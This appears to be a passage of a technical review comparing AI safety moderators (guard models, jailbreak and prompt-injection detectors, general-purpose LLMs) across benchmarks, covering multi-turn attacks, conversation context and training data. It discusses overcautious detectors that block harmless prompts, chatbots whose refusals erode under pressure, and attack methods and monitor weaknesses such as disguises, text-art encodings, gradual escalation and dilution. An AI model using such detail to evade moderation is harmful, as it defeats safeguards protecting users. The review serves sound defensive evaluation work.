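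Ministral 3B's first place on answers also deserves some caution because a modified version of another Mistral model wrote all of them. The researchers paraphrased the synthetic requests and found that Mistral's models had no remaining advantage on them. They could not repeat this check on answers because the set contains no answers from other sources.

All the generalists received the same one-line instruction, which suited some better than others. In a separate trial on requests, a longer instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 74.5% to 84.5% and lowered GPT-5.2's from 93.9% to 86.1%. Claude's low score on requests therefore partly reflects the instruction.

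### Why the 2025 conclusion did not hold for content moderation

Mariaccia and colleagues concluded in 2025 that detection depends on general ability, not specialised training. The 2026 paper, which Mariaccia co-wrote, revises that conclusion for harmful requests and answers. The two studies used different products, tasks and data, so they don't show that specialised moderators caught up in between.

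The choice of products probably matters most. The five in the 2025 ranking included none of the guard models that did well in 2026, partly because the researchers deliberately picked products that GuardBench had not covered. WildGuard, which was available in 2024, detected over 91% of both harmful requests and unsafe answers in the 2026 test. If the 2025 test had included it, generalists might not have led by so much.

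Llama Guard 4's results can be compared only roughly between the studies, because Mariaccia and colleagues reported them by category without ranking it. Averaging its results across the eleven categories of direct harmful prompts gives a detection rate of about 63% in 2025, and it detected 70% of harmful requests in 2026. It trailed most generalists both times. Lakera Guard's rate rose more, from 67% to 90%, perhaps because the product got better or the later prompts were easier.

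The studies also tested the products on different tasks. The 2025 study's combined score covered both direct questions and jailbreaks, so a jailbreak detector lost points for missing direct questions. In 2026, Waibl and colleagues ran most specialised moderators only on the task they were built for. The 2025 design is more useful to an operator who wants one product to handle everything, while the 2026 design is more useful to one who can combine a guard model with a separate jailbreak detector.

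Differences in the harm categories could have helped or hurt the generalists. The 2025 test had a category for expert advice, in which the generalists detected only 3% to 30% of harmful prompts, compared with 47% for Llama Guard 4. The 2026 test has no such category, which removes one of the generalists' weakest areas.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Generalists did keep their lead on jailbreaks. Waibl and colleagues tested 14 generalists and five dedicated detectors on four datasets totaling 19,049 prompts. They made one of the datasets by disguising their own harmful and harmless requests in various ways. Generalists had the higher median detection rate on three of the four datasets.

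| Moderator | Type | Jailbreaks detected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | Dedicated detector | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | Generalist | 90.5% | 15.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Generalist | 88.2% | 14.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Generalist | 86.9% | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Generalist | 86.4% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | Generalist | 81.5% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Generalist | 77.7% | 14.4% |
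| PIGuard | Dedicated detector | 72.7% | 58.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | Generalist | 68.2% | 6.1% |

Lakera Guard had the highest detection rate, but it flagged harmless prompts almost as often as harmful ones. The median false positive rate was 50.4% for the dedicated detectors and 14.2% for the generalists.

Much of this difference comes from how the test labels prompts. It counts harmless requests in a jailbreak disguise as safe, so a detector built to recognise the disguise gets a false positive for working as intended. An operator who wants to block every attempted jailbreak, even when the request is harmless, could reasonably reject that labelling. Someone who wants to stop harm without blocking odd but harmless prompts would accept it, and the dedicated detectors did poorly for that purpose.

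The detectors had the higher median on one dataset, a collection of publicly shared jailbreaks. The calculated medians are about 92% for the detectors and 73% for the generalists. The researchers used no harmless prompts from this collection, so there is no false positive rate for it. The detectors may also have seen similar prompts in training, though the researchers didn't test this.

Generalists react to disguises too. In one of the datasets, their median false positive rate rose from 2.8% for prompts with one disguise to 23.2% for prompts with three or more, while their detection rate hardly changed. All the harmless prompts in that dataset disguise the same sentence, so the exact figures may not apply to other requests.

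When the researchers disguised the request as a picture made of text characters, 17 of the 19 systems detected fewer than half of the harmful prompts. The other two detected at least half, but also flagged most of the harmless prompts.

Of the specialised moderators that led on ordinary content, the researchers tested only Lakera Guard on jailbreaks, so these results don't show that generalists beat guard models on that task. Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard might do better or worse than the dedicated detectors at detecting jailbreaks.

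Prompt injection is text that tries to replace the instructions a developer has given a chatbot, often from inside a web page or file. Two dedicated detectors caught the most injections. Lakera Guard caught 95.6% with a false positive rate of 14.4%, and PIGuard caught 92.1% with a false positive rate of 0.3%. The best generalist, gpt-oss-120b, caught 69.2%.

The generalists were at a disadvantage because the researchers asked them whether a prompt was harmful, and an injection can ask for something harmless. GPT-5.2 detected 96% of the injections in one dataset and 37% in the other, which suggests that the question suited only one dataset. PIGuard's result shows that a small dedicated detector can detect injections well. It is still unknown whether generalists could match it with a better instruction.

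### Newer and larger models within a family

A newer or larger generalist model isn't reliably better at catching attacks. Waibl and colleagues used the jailbreak datasets to compare six pairs of models, each pair from the same family. The newer or larger model had a lower false positive rate in five pairs, but in three of those five it also caught fewer attacks.

| Change of model | Jailbreaks detected | False positive rate |
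|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | 76.6% to 77.7% | 25.6% to 14.4% |
| Ministral 3B to 14B | 74.4% to 68.3% | 29.3% to 9.7% |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 90.5% to 86.4% | 15.9% to 12.5% |

This is a clear improvement for Claude, because its false positives fell by almost half at a similar detection rate. Ministral 14B's detection rate fell by six points and its false positive rate by about 20, which many operators would accept. GPT-5.4's detection rate fell slightly more than its false positive rate, so it may just be flagging less of everything.

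The larger gpt-oss model is the exception. It detected 88.2% of jailbreaks, compared with 67.3% for the smaller one, but had a higher false positive rate. The smaller model also returned no usable verdict on more than a quarter of the prompts. Its score excludes these prompts, but the operator of a live system would have to decide how to handle them.

### Real incidents in RealHarm

Both of these benchmarks consist largely of text written or adapted for testing. For *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) used conversations that had caused public trouble for the company running the chatbot. They reviewed more than 700 incidents and kept 68 for which all or a large part of the conversation was public. They then wrote a safe version of each by changing only the chatbot's messages, starting from a GPT-4o draft. In one incident, Meta's BlenderBot called a Dutch politician a terrorist,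 and the corrected version defines terrorism without naming her.

Ten moderation systems and three generalists were tested on all 136 conversations. The published false positive rates are actually false discovery rates, the share of a system's flags that were false alarms. For example, LLM Guard's published 40.23% is 35 false alarms divided by 87 flags. The table below shows the recalculated false positive rates, which divide each system's false alarms by the number of safe conversations, 68.

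| Moderator | Unsafe conversations detected (of 68) | Safe conversations flagged (of 68) | False positive rate (arithmetic) | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61 (90%) | 5 | 7% | 8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 (88%) | 3 | 4% | 5% |
| LLM Guard | 52 (76%) | 35 | 51% | 40% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51 (75%) | 2 | 3% | 4% |
| LangchainEval | 47 (69%) | 8 | 12% | 15% |
| Lakera Guard | 38 (56%) | 33 | 49% | 46% |
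| Granite Guardian | 34 (50%) | 17 | 25% | 33% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 (49%) | 1 | 1% | 3% |
| Llama Guard with Prompt Guard | 29 (43%) | 12 | 18% | 29% |
| Mistral's moderation service | 29 (43%) | 19 | 28% | 40% |
| ShieldGemma | 24 (35%) | 12 | 18% | 33% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 8 (12%) | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Perspective API | 7 (10%) | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The correction makes LLM Guard look worse and most of the guard models look better. It doesn't change the main result, that GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet detected far more unsafe content than any of the ten moderation systems, with few false alarms.

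Model type is only one possible cause of the gap in this test. The generalists received the whole conversation, while most of the other systems judged single messages or the latest turn. The generalists' instructions also listed the ten hazard categories that Le Jeune and colleagues had derived from these same incidents. Because model type, context and policy changed together, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

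Policy must account for part of the gap. More than a third of the incidents involved misinformation, which most moderators aren't designed to detect and often couldn't detect without a source of facts. Other categories include damage to a company's brand and replies that lose track of the conversation. OpenAI's policy doesn't cover a chatbot inventing a discount, for example, so its service's 12% detection rate partly measures how few of the incidents fall under that policy.

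LangchainEval's result weakly suggests that seeing the conversation helps a moderator detect unsafe content. Like the two leading generalists, it relies on a proprietary language model, but it cannot take in a conversation. It detected 69% of unsafe content, more than most of the products but less than those two generalists. It also differed from the generalists in other ways, so the gap may have another cause.

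The scoring also treated safe and unsafe conversations differently for systems that can't handle a full conversation. A flag on any message, including the user's, counted as a detection in the unsafe set, but only flags on the chatbot's messages counted as false alarms in the safe set. This helped the weaker systems, so it cannot explain why the generalists did better.

Le Jeune and colleagues all work for Giskard, a company that sells testing of AI models, and a finding that existing moderators miss most real failures suits its business. They warn against treating such a small dataset as a quantitative benchmark, and the difference of one conversation between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is not meaningful. But the gap between 88% and 43% is too large to be chance, and it gives operators good reason to check whether a moderator's policy covers the failures they fear.

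### Other comparisons from 2026

Hu compared six small open general-purpose models with four guard models on the same items. All four guard models had a lower false positive rate than the general-purpose models' average of 32.9%. Llama-3.1-8B raised that average substantially by flagging 85% of the harmless items across the seven datasets. Without it, the calculated average over those datasets would be about 22%.

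The guard models were less consistent at catching harm. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, mostly in types of harm they weren't designed to detect. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types. The generalists also failed in opposite ways, with OLMo-2-7B missing 54% of harmful items and Llama-3.1-8B missing 8%. Both generalists are older and smaller than most of those Waibl and colleagues tested, so the results are weak evidence of how a current leading model would perform.

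For content that mixes several media, *Omni-UBench* (2026) found that two of the three best moderators were general-purpose models. The best overall, MiMo-V2.5, scored 91.9 on a measure that combines safety, usefulness and reliability, while OmniGuard-7B, the best model trained specifically for moderation, scored 86.0. On safety alone, OmniGuard-7B scored 67.1 and the general-purpose Qwen3-Omni-30B scored 87.2. Specialised moderators for mixed media may be less developed than those for text, where specialised and general-purpose models perform about equally well.

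### The missing in-house classifiers

None of these comparisons ranks the classifiers that large laboratories run around their own chatbots. Mariaccia and colleagues had no access to them, and Waibl and colleagues left them out. Claude's score as a generalist moderator therefore doesn't measure the protection Anthropic's classifiers give to Claude's users.

Some of the providers' own filtering still affects the results. When a provider's filter blocked a request, Waibl and colleagues counted the block as a "harmful" verdict, which was correct or incorrect depending on the item. Google's filter blocked about 33 of the 100 answer pairs on harm to minors before Gemini 2.5 Flash could give a verdict. Gemini's 97% detection rate in that category is therefore partly due to the filter, and a developer using the same model without it might get a different result.

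## How much of the conversation should a moderator see?

A moderator that judges a chatbot's answer needs at least the question before it, and it needs the earlier turns when a harmful request is spread over several messages. With more context, though, the check takes longer, harmless text can hide the harmful part, and an old message can keep triggering flags after the subject has changed. Few studies vary the amount of context while holding everything else fixed. In RealHarm, for instance, the moderators that read whole conversations did best, but they also had a different policy from the rest.

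### From one message to the whole conversation

Suppose the library chatbot's policy forbids it to reveal how a novel ends. At turn 1 a reader asks who the suspects are, and the chatbot lists the cook, the nephew, the doctor and the gardener. At turns 2 and 3 the reader asks whether the cook and the nephew have alibis, and the chatbot says where each was. At turn 4 the reader asks, "And the doctor?" The chatbot replies, "He was at the hospital all night."

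| What the moderator reads at turn 4 | Likely verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The reader's message alone | Safe | The question could be about anything |
| The answer alone | Safe | A man spent a night at a hospital |
| The answer with its question | Safe | It is one detail about one character |
| The last two turns | Safe | Two characters have alibis, out of an unknown number |
| The whole conversation | Unsafe | Only the gardener is left |

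More context can also show that an answer is harmless. "It was the gardener" looks like a spoiler on its own, but it isn't one if the reader asked who finds the body in chapter one. A moderator that reads only answers would probably flag it.

### Checking the request, the answer or both

An input check has to guess what the chatbot will answer, while an output check can read the answer itself.

Rebedea and colleagues used 100 harmful and 100 helpful prompts to measure what each added check contributed. They used text-davinci-003 as the chatbot, an OpenAI model that refused few requests on its own.

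| Checks in place | Harmful prompts blocked | Helpful prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0% |
| Input only | 87% | 3% |
| Input and output | 97% | 5% |

The output check stopped 10 of the 13 harmful prompts that had got past the input check, but it also blocked another two helpful prompts. These figures don't show how well an output check would have done alone. They are also mainly of historical interest, because the paper dates from 2023 and the checks add less when the chatbot itself refuses more harmful prompts. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which refused most of the harmful prompts on its own, gained only about six points from both checks together.

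Each check in this test received a single message. The input check received the request and the output check received the answer, so the test doesn't measure how much context helps.

In the 2026 benchmark by Waibl and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5, a newer model, detected 65% of harmful requests and 92% of unsafe answers. Suppose an operator used it for both checks, and the chatbot gave an unsafe answer to every harmful request that got through. If the errors of the two checks were independent, together they would stop roughly 97% of the harmful exchanges (1 − 0.35 × 0.08). The true figure is probably lower, because a request that gets past the first check may well lead to an answer that is also hard to recognise as unsafe. The second check also adds false alarms.

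### How harm builds up over several turns

Some attacks begin with innocent requests and escalate gradually, so no single turn looks unsafe. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) reviews such attacks, including a collection of 537 multi-turn jailbreaks written by people, and concludes that a detector has to consider the earlier turns.

Harm can build up without an attacker. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, discuss chatbots used in education, therapy and care. A mental-health chatbot told to recommend professional help when a user shows signs of self-harm may fail to do so when the signs emerge gradually. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* gives the example of a student who makes a series of reasonable requests, first for a hint and then for more specific guidance,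 and ends up with the full solution to an assignment.

Longer conversations can also weaken a chatbot's refusals. In *MultiTurnPSB*, Sheoran and Hao (2026) had an adversary press GPT-4.1-mini, acting as a medical chatbot, for four turns. The share of unsafe answers rose from 35% to nearly 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at a statistically indistinguishable level, but by turn 4 the two models differed by a factor of 19, which a single-turn test would have missed.

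This is good evidence for testing chatbots over several turns, but weaker evidence for showing moderators the whole conversation, because an unsafe medical answer at turn 4 may be easy to recognise from that one exchange. A moderator needs the history only when the answers are harmful in combination or when the meaning of the latest one depends on earlier turns.

Conversation history made almost no difference to the results in *HRGuard* (2026), which describes a system that detects attempts to manipulate relationships in conversations. The system can act on the current turn's risk score, a score accumulated over the conversation, or both. These versions all gave essentially identical results because the attackers' individual messages already scored far above the threshold. The results are approximate, since the researchers applied the different rules to existing judgments without rerunning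 the conversations. The attackers were also fairly open about what they wanted, so the results aren't evidence against using history to detect a request split into harmless-looking parts.

### Turning a conversation into one score per turn

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* calls this gradual build-up Conversational Risk Accumulation, or CRA. A conversation counts as CRA if the whole conversation breaks the policy, a single-turn moderator scores every turn below its threshold, and a moderator that also uses the history scores at least one turn above its own threshold. Which conversations count therefore depends on the moderators used. Fewer would count with a better single-turn moderator, and a harmful conversation that neither moderator detects is excluded.

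The paper's method calculates three signals after each turn.

Drift measures how far the conversation has moved from its opening topic. A small language model turns the user's original purpose and a summary of the current state into two vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning. Drift is one minus the cosine similarity of the vectors, so it is 0 when they point in the same direction and 2 when they point in opposite directions. It also rises when a user innocently changes the subject.

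Accumulation measures how much sensitive detail the chatbot has revealed. A program extracts people, organisations and places from the answers and records which attributes of each have been revealed, such as a person's employer, location and schedule. Each attribute has a weight, from 0.05 for public information to 0.35 for restricted information. For each person, organisation or place, the program multiplies the total weight of the revealed attributes by the square of the share of attributes revealed. It then adds up the results and divides by the maximum possible weight. For a single person whose attributes all have equal weight, half a profile scores 0.125 (0.5 × 0.5²) and a complete profile scores 1. The squaring reflects the idea that the last few details do the most to identify someone.

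The falling refusal signal rises as the chatbot refuses less often. The method marks which of the chatbot's recent answers (six by default) contain a refusal, then fits a straight line through the marks. The published version detects refusals by keywords, which agreed with Llama Guard 3's labels no better than chance on 200 turns (a kappa of 0.00), so this signal may be unreliable.

The simplest way to combine the signals is a weighted average, after rescaling drift and falling refusal to lie between 0 and 1:

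CRA score at turn t = 0.35 × drift + 0.45 × accumulation + 0.20 × falling refusal

This average performed little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.60 on the paper's first synthetic test. The main method is therefore CRA-Net, a neural network with about 52,000 parameters. After each turn, it takes in the three signals and five other values, including the length of the answer and the score from a single-turn moderator. It keeps a memory of earlier turns and estimates the probability that the conversation is unsafe. The conversation's score is the highest estimate so far.

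When a moderator scores each turn, researchers can measure turns-to-detection, the number of turns before the moderator first flags an unsafe conversation. They can count from the start of the conversation or from the turn where it became unsafe. Like the detection rate, this measure means little without the false positive rate. Researchers also have to state how they treat unsafe conversations that the moderator never flags.

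*Stateful Guardrails* measures how early a system flags an unsafe conversation by counting the turns that remain, so a higher number means earlier detection. In eight-turn conversations, with thresholds chosen to catch 90% of the unsafe ones, CRA-Net flagged these an average of 1.83 turns before the end and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the harmless ones. CRA-Net DA, a variant trained to ignore the type of attack, flagged unsafe conversations an average of 3.65 turns before the end, but it wrongly flagged 29% of the harmless ones.

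The paper defines this measure inconsistently, as the number of turns left before the conversation ends in one passage and before the attack begins in another. The first definition is more plausible, because under the second, CRA-Net would have flagged the conversation before the user had done anything wrong.

### Results on synthetic and human-written conversations

The paper's main test, CRA-Bench, began with 1,200 synthetic conversations, each with eight user turns. Half are unsafe, and each type of attack has harmless counterparts on similar topics. Later versions have reworded text and two more types of attack.

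CRA-Net's AUROC was 0.993 on the first version but fell to 0.829 after the rewording, which suggests that the network had partly memorised phrases. CRA-Net DA scored 0.919 on both. Neither network detects unfamiliar attacks well. When trained on four of the five attack types and tested on the one left out, CRA-Net had an average AUROC of 0.63 and CRA-Net DA 0.65, so the paper doesn't present either as a general detector of new types of attack.

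Moderators that read the whole transcript did better, even without training on CRA-Bench. GPT-4o-mini reached an AUROC of 1.000 on the original and reworded conversations with three types of attack. With all five types, Llama Guard 3-1B scored 0.996 and Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B scored 0.992. Such high scores from small guard models suggest that the synthetic conversations are easy to classify from their text.

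A second test used 750 unsafe conversations that the paper describes as human-written and 222 harmless ones, all with three user turns. Both CRA-Nets had been trained only on synthetic text.

| Moderator | AUROC | False positive rate at 90% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B | 0.997 | 100% |
| CRA-Net DA | 0.929 | 15% |
| CRA-Net | 0.919 | 16% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 0.695 | 100% |
| Drift alone | 0.616 | 64% |
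| Weighted average of the three signals | 0.063 | 99% |

The two figures for Qwen3Guard can't both be right if they describe the same conversations. If a moderator could only detect 90% of unsafe conversations by flagging all the harmless ones, its AUROC would be below 0.95. The 100% false-positive rate may come from a problem with setting the threshold. Until someone resolves the conflict, Qwen3Guard's near-perfect result needs independent confirmation.

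Llama Guard's fall from 0.996 to 0.695 shows how misleading a synthetic test can be. But the human test also has a serious weakness, because its unsafe conversations come from a dataset called CoSafe and its harmless ones from ShareGPT, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. The two sources may differ in topic, style and the chatbot that wrote the answers, so a moderator could separate them partly by recognising the source. A better test would take harmless and unsafe conversations from the same users or have the same people write both.

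CRA-Net also did much worse at its preset threshold. It caught only 20.7% of the unsafe human conversations and wrongly flagged 1.8% of the harmless ones. If 1% of conversations were unsafe, about 90% of its flags would be wrong. The AUROC of 0.919 shows that CRA-Net usually ranks unsafe conversations above harmless ones, but an operator would have to set a new threshold on its own traffic.

The same team designed CRA-Net, the synthetic benchmark and the human test, so independent replication would be valuable. The paper acknowledges that Qwen3Guard scored higher, and recommends CRA-Net mainly where an operator wants a score after every turn that takes little computing, and an explanation of which signal rose. However, an operator could also get a score per turn, which the paper treats as CRA-Net's advantage, by running a guard model on the transcript after every turn, though this takes more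 computing.

### A dataset that a turn counter can solve

A test of context can go wrong when conversation length predicts the label, as it does in the version of CoSafe that *Stateful Guardrails* examined. All 750 conversations labelled unsafe have three user turns, and all 1,050 in the comparison group have one, so a program that only counts turns achieves an AUROC of 1.0. The weighted average of the three signals also scored almost 1.0, even though it is nearly useless on conversations of equal length.

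Splitting the results by length doesn't help, because all conversations of the same length have the same label. GPT-4o-mini reads the content but scored only 0.66, perhaps because it flagged the direct attacks in the comparison group, which the test counts as negatives.

The weighted average fell to 0.083, far below chance, when harmless three-turn ShareGPT chats replaced the original comparison group. The harmless chats scored higher because they covered more topics. A study that claims a benefit from context should therefore report how well turn-counting alone performs on the same data.

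### Stopping the answer that completes the harm

If each answer adds a little, the system has to decide which one to block. *One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proposes blocking the first answer that would give the user enough to act harmfully. Its moderator, TurnGate, reads the conversation together with the chatbot's next answer. In the library example, it should allow the first two alibis and block the third. Blocking earlier would refuse a reader who is just discussing the plot, and blocking at turn 5 would be too late because the reader would already know the culprit.

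Shen and colleagues built a dataset to train and test TurnGate. It contains attacks that branch in different directions, with labels for the earliest turn at which an answer would enable harm, and harmless conversations that resemble the attacks. They report that TurnGate detects harmful intent substantially better than existing methods, rarely refuses harmless requests, and also works on other subjects, attack methods and chatbots.

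The task definition is useful even if the results turn out to be optimistic, because it evaluates moderators on when they intervene. Before relying on the claim, an operator also needs to know how often "rarely" is, because most blocks could still be wrong if attacks are rare.

People can also disagree about which turn is the right one. A reader who already suspects the gardener may need only one alibi, and annotators can't know that. A user could also ask about the cook in one conversation and the doctor in another, and a moderator that sees only one conversation would miss the connection.

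*THRD* (2026) judges the intent of the whole conversation, but it evaluates an answer only after the user has received it, and uses the result at the next turn. *THRD* argues that a single partly helpful answer rarely amounts to a complete violation. Evaluating answers after delivery may work for the early steps of an attack, but it fails if the current answer completes the harm, a problem that a check before delivery avoids.

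An earlier method, *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025), trains a moderator on human-labelled conversations and has it warn the chatbot about hidden intent. The paper reports a 51.2% reduction in successful attacks. That figure depends on both the moderator's detection and the chatbot's response to the warning, so it doesn't show how much seeing the conversation helped the moderator.

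### What more context costs

Harmless text can dilute a harmful request. One type of attack in CRA-Bench surrounds the request with long, innocent messages on other subjects. The weighted average of the three signals had an AUROC of only 0.26 on this type, so it usually ranked harmless conversations as riskier than the attacks. Llama Guard 3-1B and Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B both scored 1.000 on the same test. Dilution clearly hurts simple averages, but these results don't show that it affects guard models. The conversations had only eight user turns, so guard models could still have trouble with much longer ones.

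Delay grows with the length of the conversation. In *Stateful Guardrails*, calculating the three signals took 73 milliseconds per turn in an eight-turn conversation, 407 milliseconds at 32 turns and 1,743 milliseconds at 128 turns, because the program reprocessed the earlier turns each time. The network took only 0.2 milliseconds for eight turns, but it can't run without the signals. Llama Guard 3-1B processed a whole eight-turn transcript in 84 milliseconds. The two ran in different software, so the comparison is rough, but it gives reason to doubt that the signal-based method needs much less computing time for short conversations.

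Limiting the moderator to the last few turns keeps the delay down but loses older information. If the chatbot reveals something about a person at turn 5 and adds to it at turn 45, a short window will contain only the second detail. Windows can also make detection slower. The falling-refusal signal needs a full window of answers, six turns by default, after refusals begin to decline. In the test by Sheoran and Hao, the medical chatbot was already giving mostly unsafe answers by turn 4.

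A small change in the threshold for flagging whole conversations can greatly change the number of false alarms. On the version of CRA-Bench with five types of attack, CRA-Net DA flagged all of the ordinary ShareGPT chats at a threshold of 0.476 and none at 0.492. The paper recommends the higher threshold and reports that it caught 100% of the unsafe synthetic conversations, compared with 90% at the lower one. Raising a threshold can't catch more of the same conversations, so the 90% is probably the target from the calibration data rather than a test result. Even if the higher threshold works on this sample, a small difference in another operator's traffic could bring back most of the false alarms.

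Old messages can also cause false alarms long after they stop being relevant. Suppose the reader who worked out the culprit goes on to ask about the library's opening hours. The conversation still contains the spoiler, so a moderator that judges the whole conversation should keep labeling it unsafe. A score that records the highest risk so far can never fall, so one mistaken flag at turn 2 would mark every later turn. If the moderator instead judged only the latest answer, using the earlier turns as context, it would pass the answer about opening hours, and its labels would show when the chatbot had returned to safe answers.

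## Do size, training and reasoning make a better moderator?

Guard models tend to improve with size up to about 4 to 8 billion parameters, and further growth adds little. Training examples in the right language and subject can matter more than size. It is less clear whether writing out its reasoning before giving a verdict helps a guard model, because the models that do this were also trained on different data. Most scores below are F1 out of 100.

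### Size

Alibaba released Qwen3Guard in three sizes, all built on the same family of language models, which makes it a fairly clean test of size. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives these averages, using whichever of strict and loose mode scored better on each test set:

| Test | 0.6 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| English requests | 88.1 | 89.3 | 90.0 |
| English answers | 82.0 | 83.7 | 83.9 |
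| Chinese requests | 80.8 | 84.6 | 85.1 |
| Chinese answers | 84.9 | 87.3 | 87.1 |
| Requests in many languages | 74.8 | 81.6 | 85.0 |
| Answers in many languages | 74.2 | 78.1 | 77.6 |

Increasing the model from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters raised every average score. Increasing it to 8 billion clearly helped only on multilingual requests, and two averages fell slightly. On English answers, the two larger models tie at 83.6 if both use strict mode throughout. Their gap on English requests may also be smaller than it looks, because the report gives the 4-billion model's strict score on WildGuardTest as 85.6 in one place and 88.4 in another. The higher figure would raise its average to 89.7.

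Size helps most outside the major languages. On the multilingual request test, the largest model beat the smallest by 1.9 points in English (92.1 against 90.2, in strict mode) and by 11.7 points across 30 less prominent languages (83.9 against 72.2).

In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with their own guard models, which cover 17 languages. They trained two models from the same family on the same data, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 0.5 billion. On MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts, the small model did as well as the large one in English (94.4 against 93.9) but much worse in other languages (73.6 against 86.4).

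ExpGuard, a guard model for finance, medicine and law, provides another controlled comparison. Its developers trained four sizes of one base model on the same examples, then tested them on public datasets and on their own specialist test:

| Parameters | Public requests | Public answers | Specialist requests | Specialist answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 77.9 | 69.7 | 89.6 | 92.7 |
| 3 billion | 78.7 | 74.2 | 91.3 | 93.1 |
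| 7 billion | 85.7 | 78.5 | 93.3 | 92.7 |
| 14 billion | 87.7 | 79.0 | 95.3 | 93.7 |

Model size made a large difference on the public datasets, up to 7 billion parameters, but almost none on specialist answers. Three training runs of the 7-billion-parameter model, differing only in their random starting point, scored between 91.4 and 93.3 on the specialist answers, so the largest model's one-point lead there could be due to chance.

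A larger model can also do worse. In *GuardReasoner-Omni*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a moderator for text, images, video and audio in two sizes. The 3-billion-parameter version scored 83.8 on text requests and the 7-billion-parameter version scored 82.0, although the larger one was better on video. Waibl and colleagues likewise found that larger general-purpose models aren't reliably better at catching attacks.

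### How a guard model learns to give a verdict

Developers make a guard model by fine-tuning an existing language model, which means training it further on examples of one task. Each example pairs an input like those Llama Guard receives with the correct label.

Suppose the library chatbot has named the gardener as the culprit, and the correct label is "unsafe". The model assigns a probability to every word it could write next. The training program calculates a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label, and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce it. The loss is 1.6 if the model gave "unsafe" a probability of 0.2, and 0.1 if it gave a probability of 0.9. After many examples, the model should also give the right label to exchanges it has never seen.

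This takes little computation by the standards of AI training. ExpGuard's developers used 56,653 examples in batches of 32 and kept the version from the end of the second pass, after about 3,500 adjustments to the model's parameters. Training took around three hours on four high-end chips. Kumar and colleagues reduced the computation further by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged.

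The ratio of safe to unsafe examples in the training data affects how strict the model becomes. Alibaba's team found that a model trained on twice as many safe examples as unsafe ones passed some borderline messages that it called unsafe when trained on equal numbers of each. Two guard models can therefore have different false positive rates even if they are equally good at telling safe from unsafe content.

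Cleaning up the training labels helped only a little. Alibaba's team split its training data in two and used a larger model, trained on one half, to correct the labels in the other. This raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average scores by 0.5 to 1.1 points.

### Human-written and synthetic examples

Developers need synthetic examples partly because current chatbots rarely give unsafe answers. Alibaba's team used models without safety training to write such answers. The team also paired harmful requests with harmless ones of the same form, such as how to make a cake, so that the guard model wouldn't learn to flag requests just because they contained the word "make".

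ExpGuard's developers wanted examples whose harm is visible only to someone who knows the field. In finance, a "haircut" is a reduction in the value assigned to an asset to allow for risk, so a request for ways to obscure high haircuts is a request for help with deception. The developers collected 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o write harmful prompts around them. They then removed one kind of training example at a time:

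| Training examples | Public requests | Public answers | Specialist requests | Specialist answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 56,653 | 85.7 | 78.5 | 93.3 | 92.7 |
| Without 19,907 synthetic specialist ones | 85.1 | 77.9 | 85.3 | 92.0 |
| Without 8,859 from real chatbot users | 84.1 | 77.9 | 93.2 | 92.3 |
| Without 27,887 from human-written datasets | 81.3 | 73.9 | 93.4 | 92.3 |

The synthetic examples raised scores on specialist requests by eight points and made almost no difference elsewhere. The human-written examples mattered most on public tests. But removing them also cut the training set by about half, and some came from Aegis 2.0, whose test portion is one of the public tests. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an example is more useful because a person wrote it.

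On the specialist test, *ExpGuard* reports a lead over WildGuard of 8.9 points on requests and 15.3 on answers. The specialist examples explain nearly all of the lead on requests but not the lead on answers, where ExpGuard scored 92.0 without them. A version of NVIDIA's Aegis-Guard came closer than WildGuard on answers, scoring 87.2, 5.5 points behind ExpGuard.

ExpGuard's lead over WildGuard on answers disappears when both models have the same false positive rate. At a rate of 1%, each catches 64.2% of unsafe answers, averaged over the three fields, with ExpGuard ahead in finance and WildGuard ahead in medicine and law. ExpGuard still leads on requests, catching 86.2% of unsafe ones against WildGuard's 67.0%. An operator in one of these fields therefore has good reason to use ExpGuard to check requests, but much less reason to prefer it for checking answers.

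Some of the labels in this dataset are also questionable. One example asks how to perform Durkan's test, a standard check for carpal tunnel syndrome. Two of the three language models that labelled the data classed this as unqualified professional advice, so the request counts as harmful under the majority rule. A moderator trained on such labels could block a nurse's routine question. Experts checked only the finance part of the test data. They were co-authors who work at a bank, and they saw the models' label before giving their own.

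Better synthetic training examples don't always improve a moderator's scores. When ExpGuard's developers replaced the small Mistral model that wrote their unsafe answers with a stronger model, ExpGuard gained 1.8 points on specialist answers but lost 4.2 on answers in public tests. They suggest that the small model writes more like the older chatbots in those public tests. If so, developers who choose training data by public test scores may be training their moderators for outdated chatbots.

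### Translated examples and other languages

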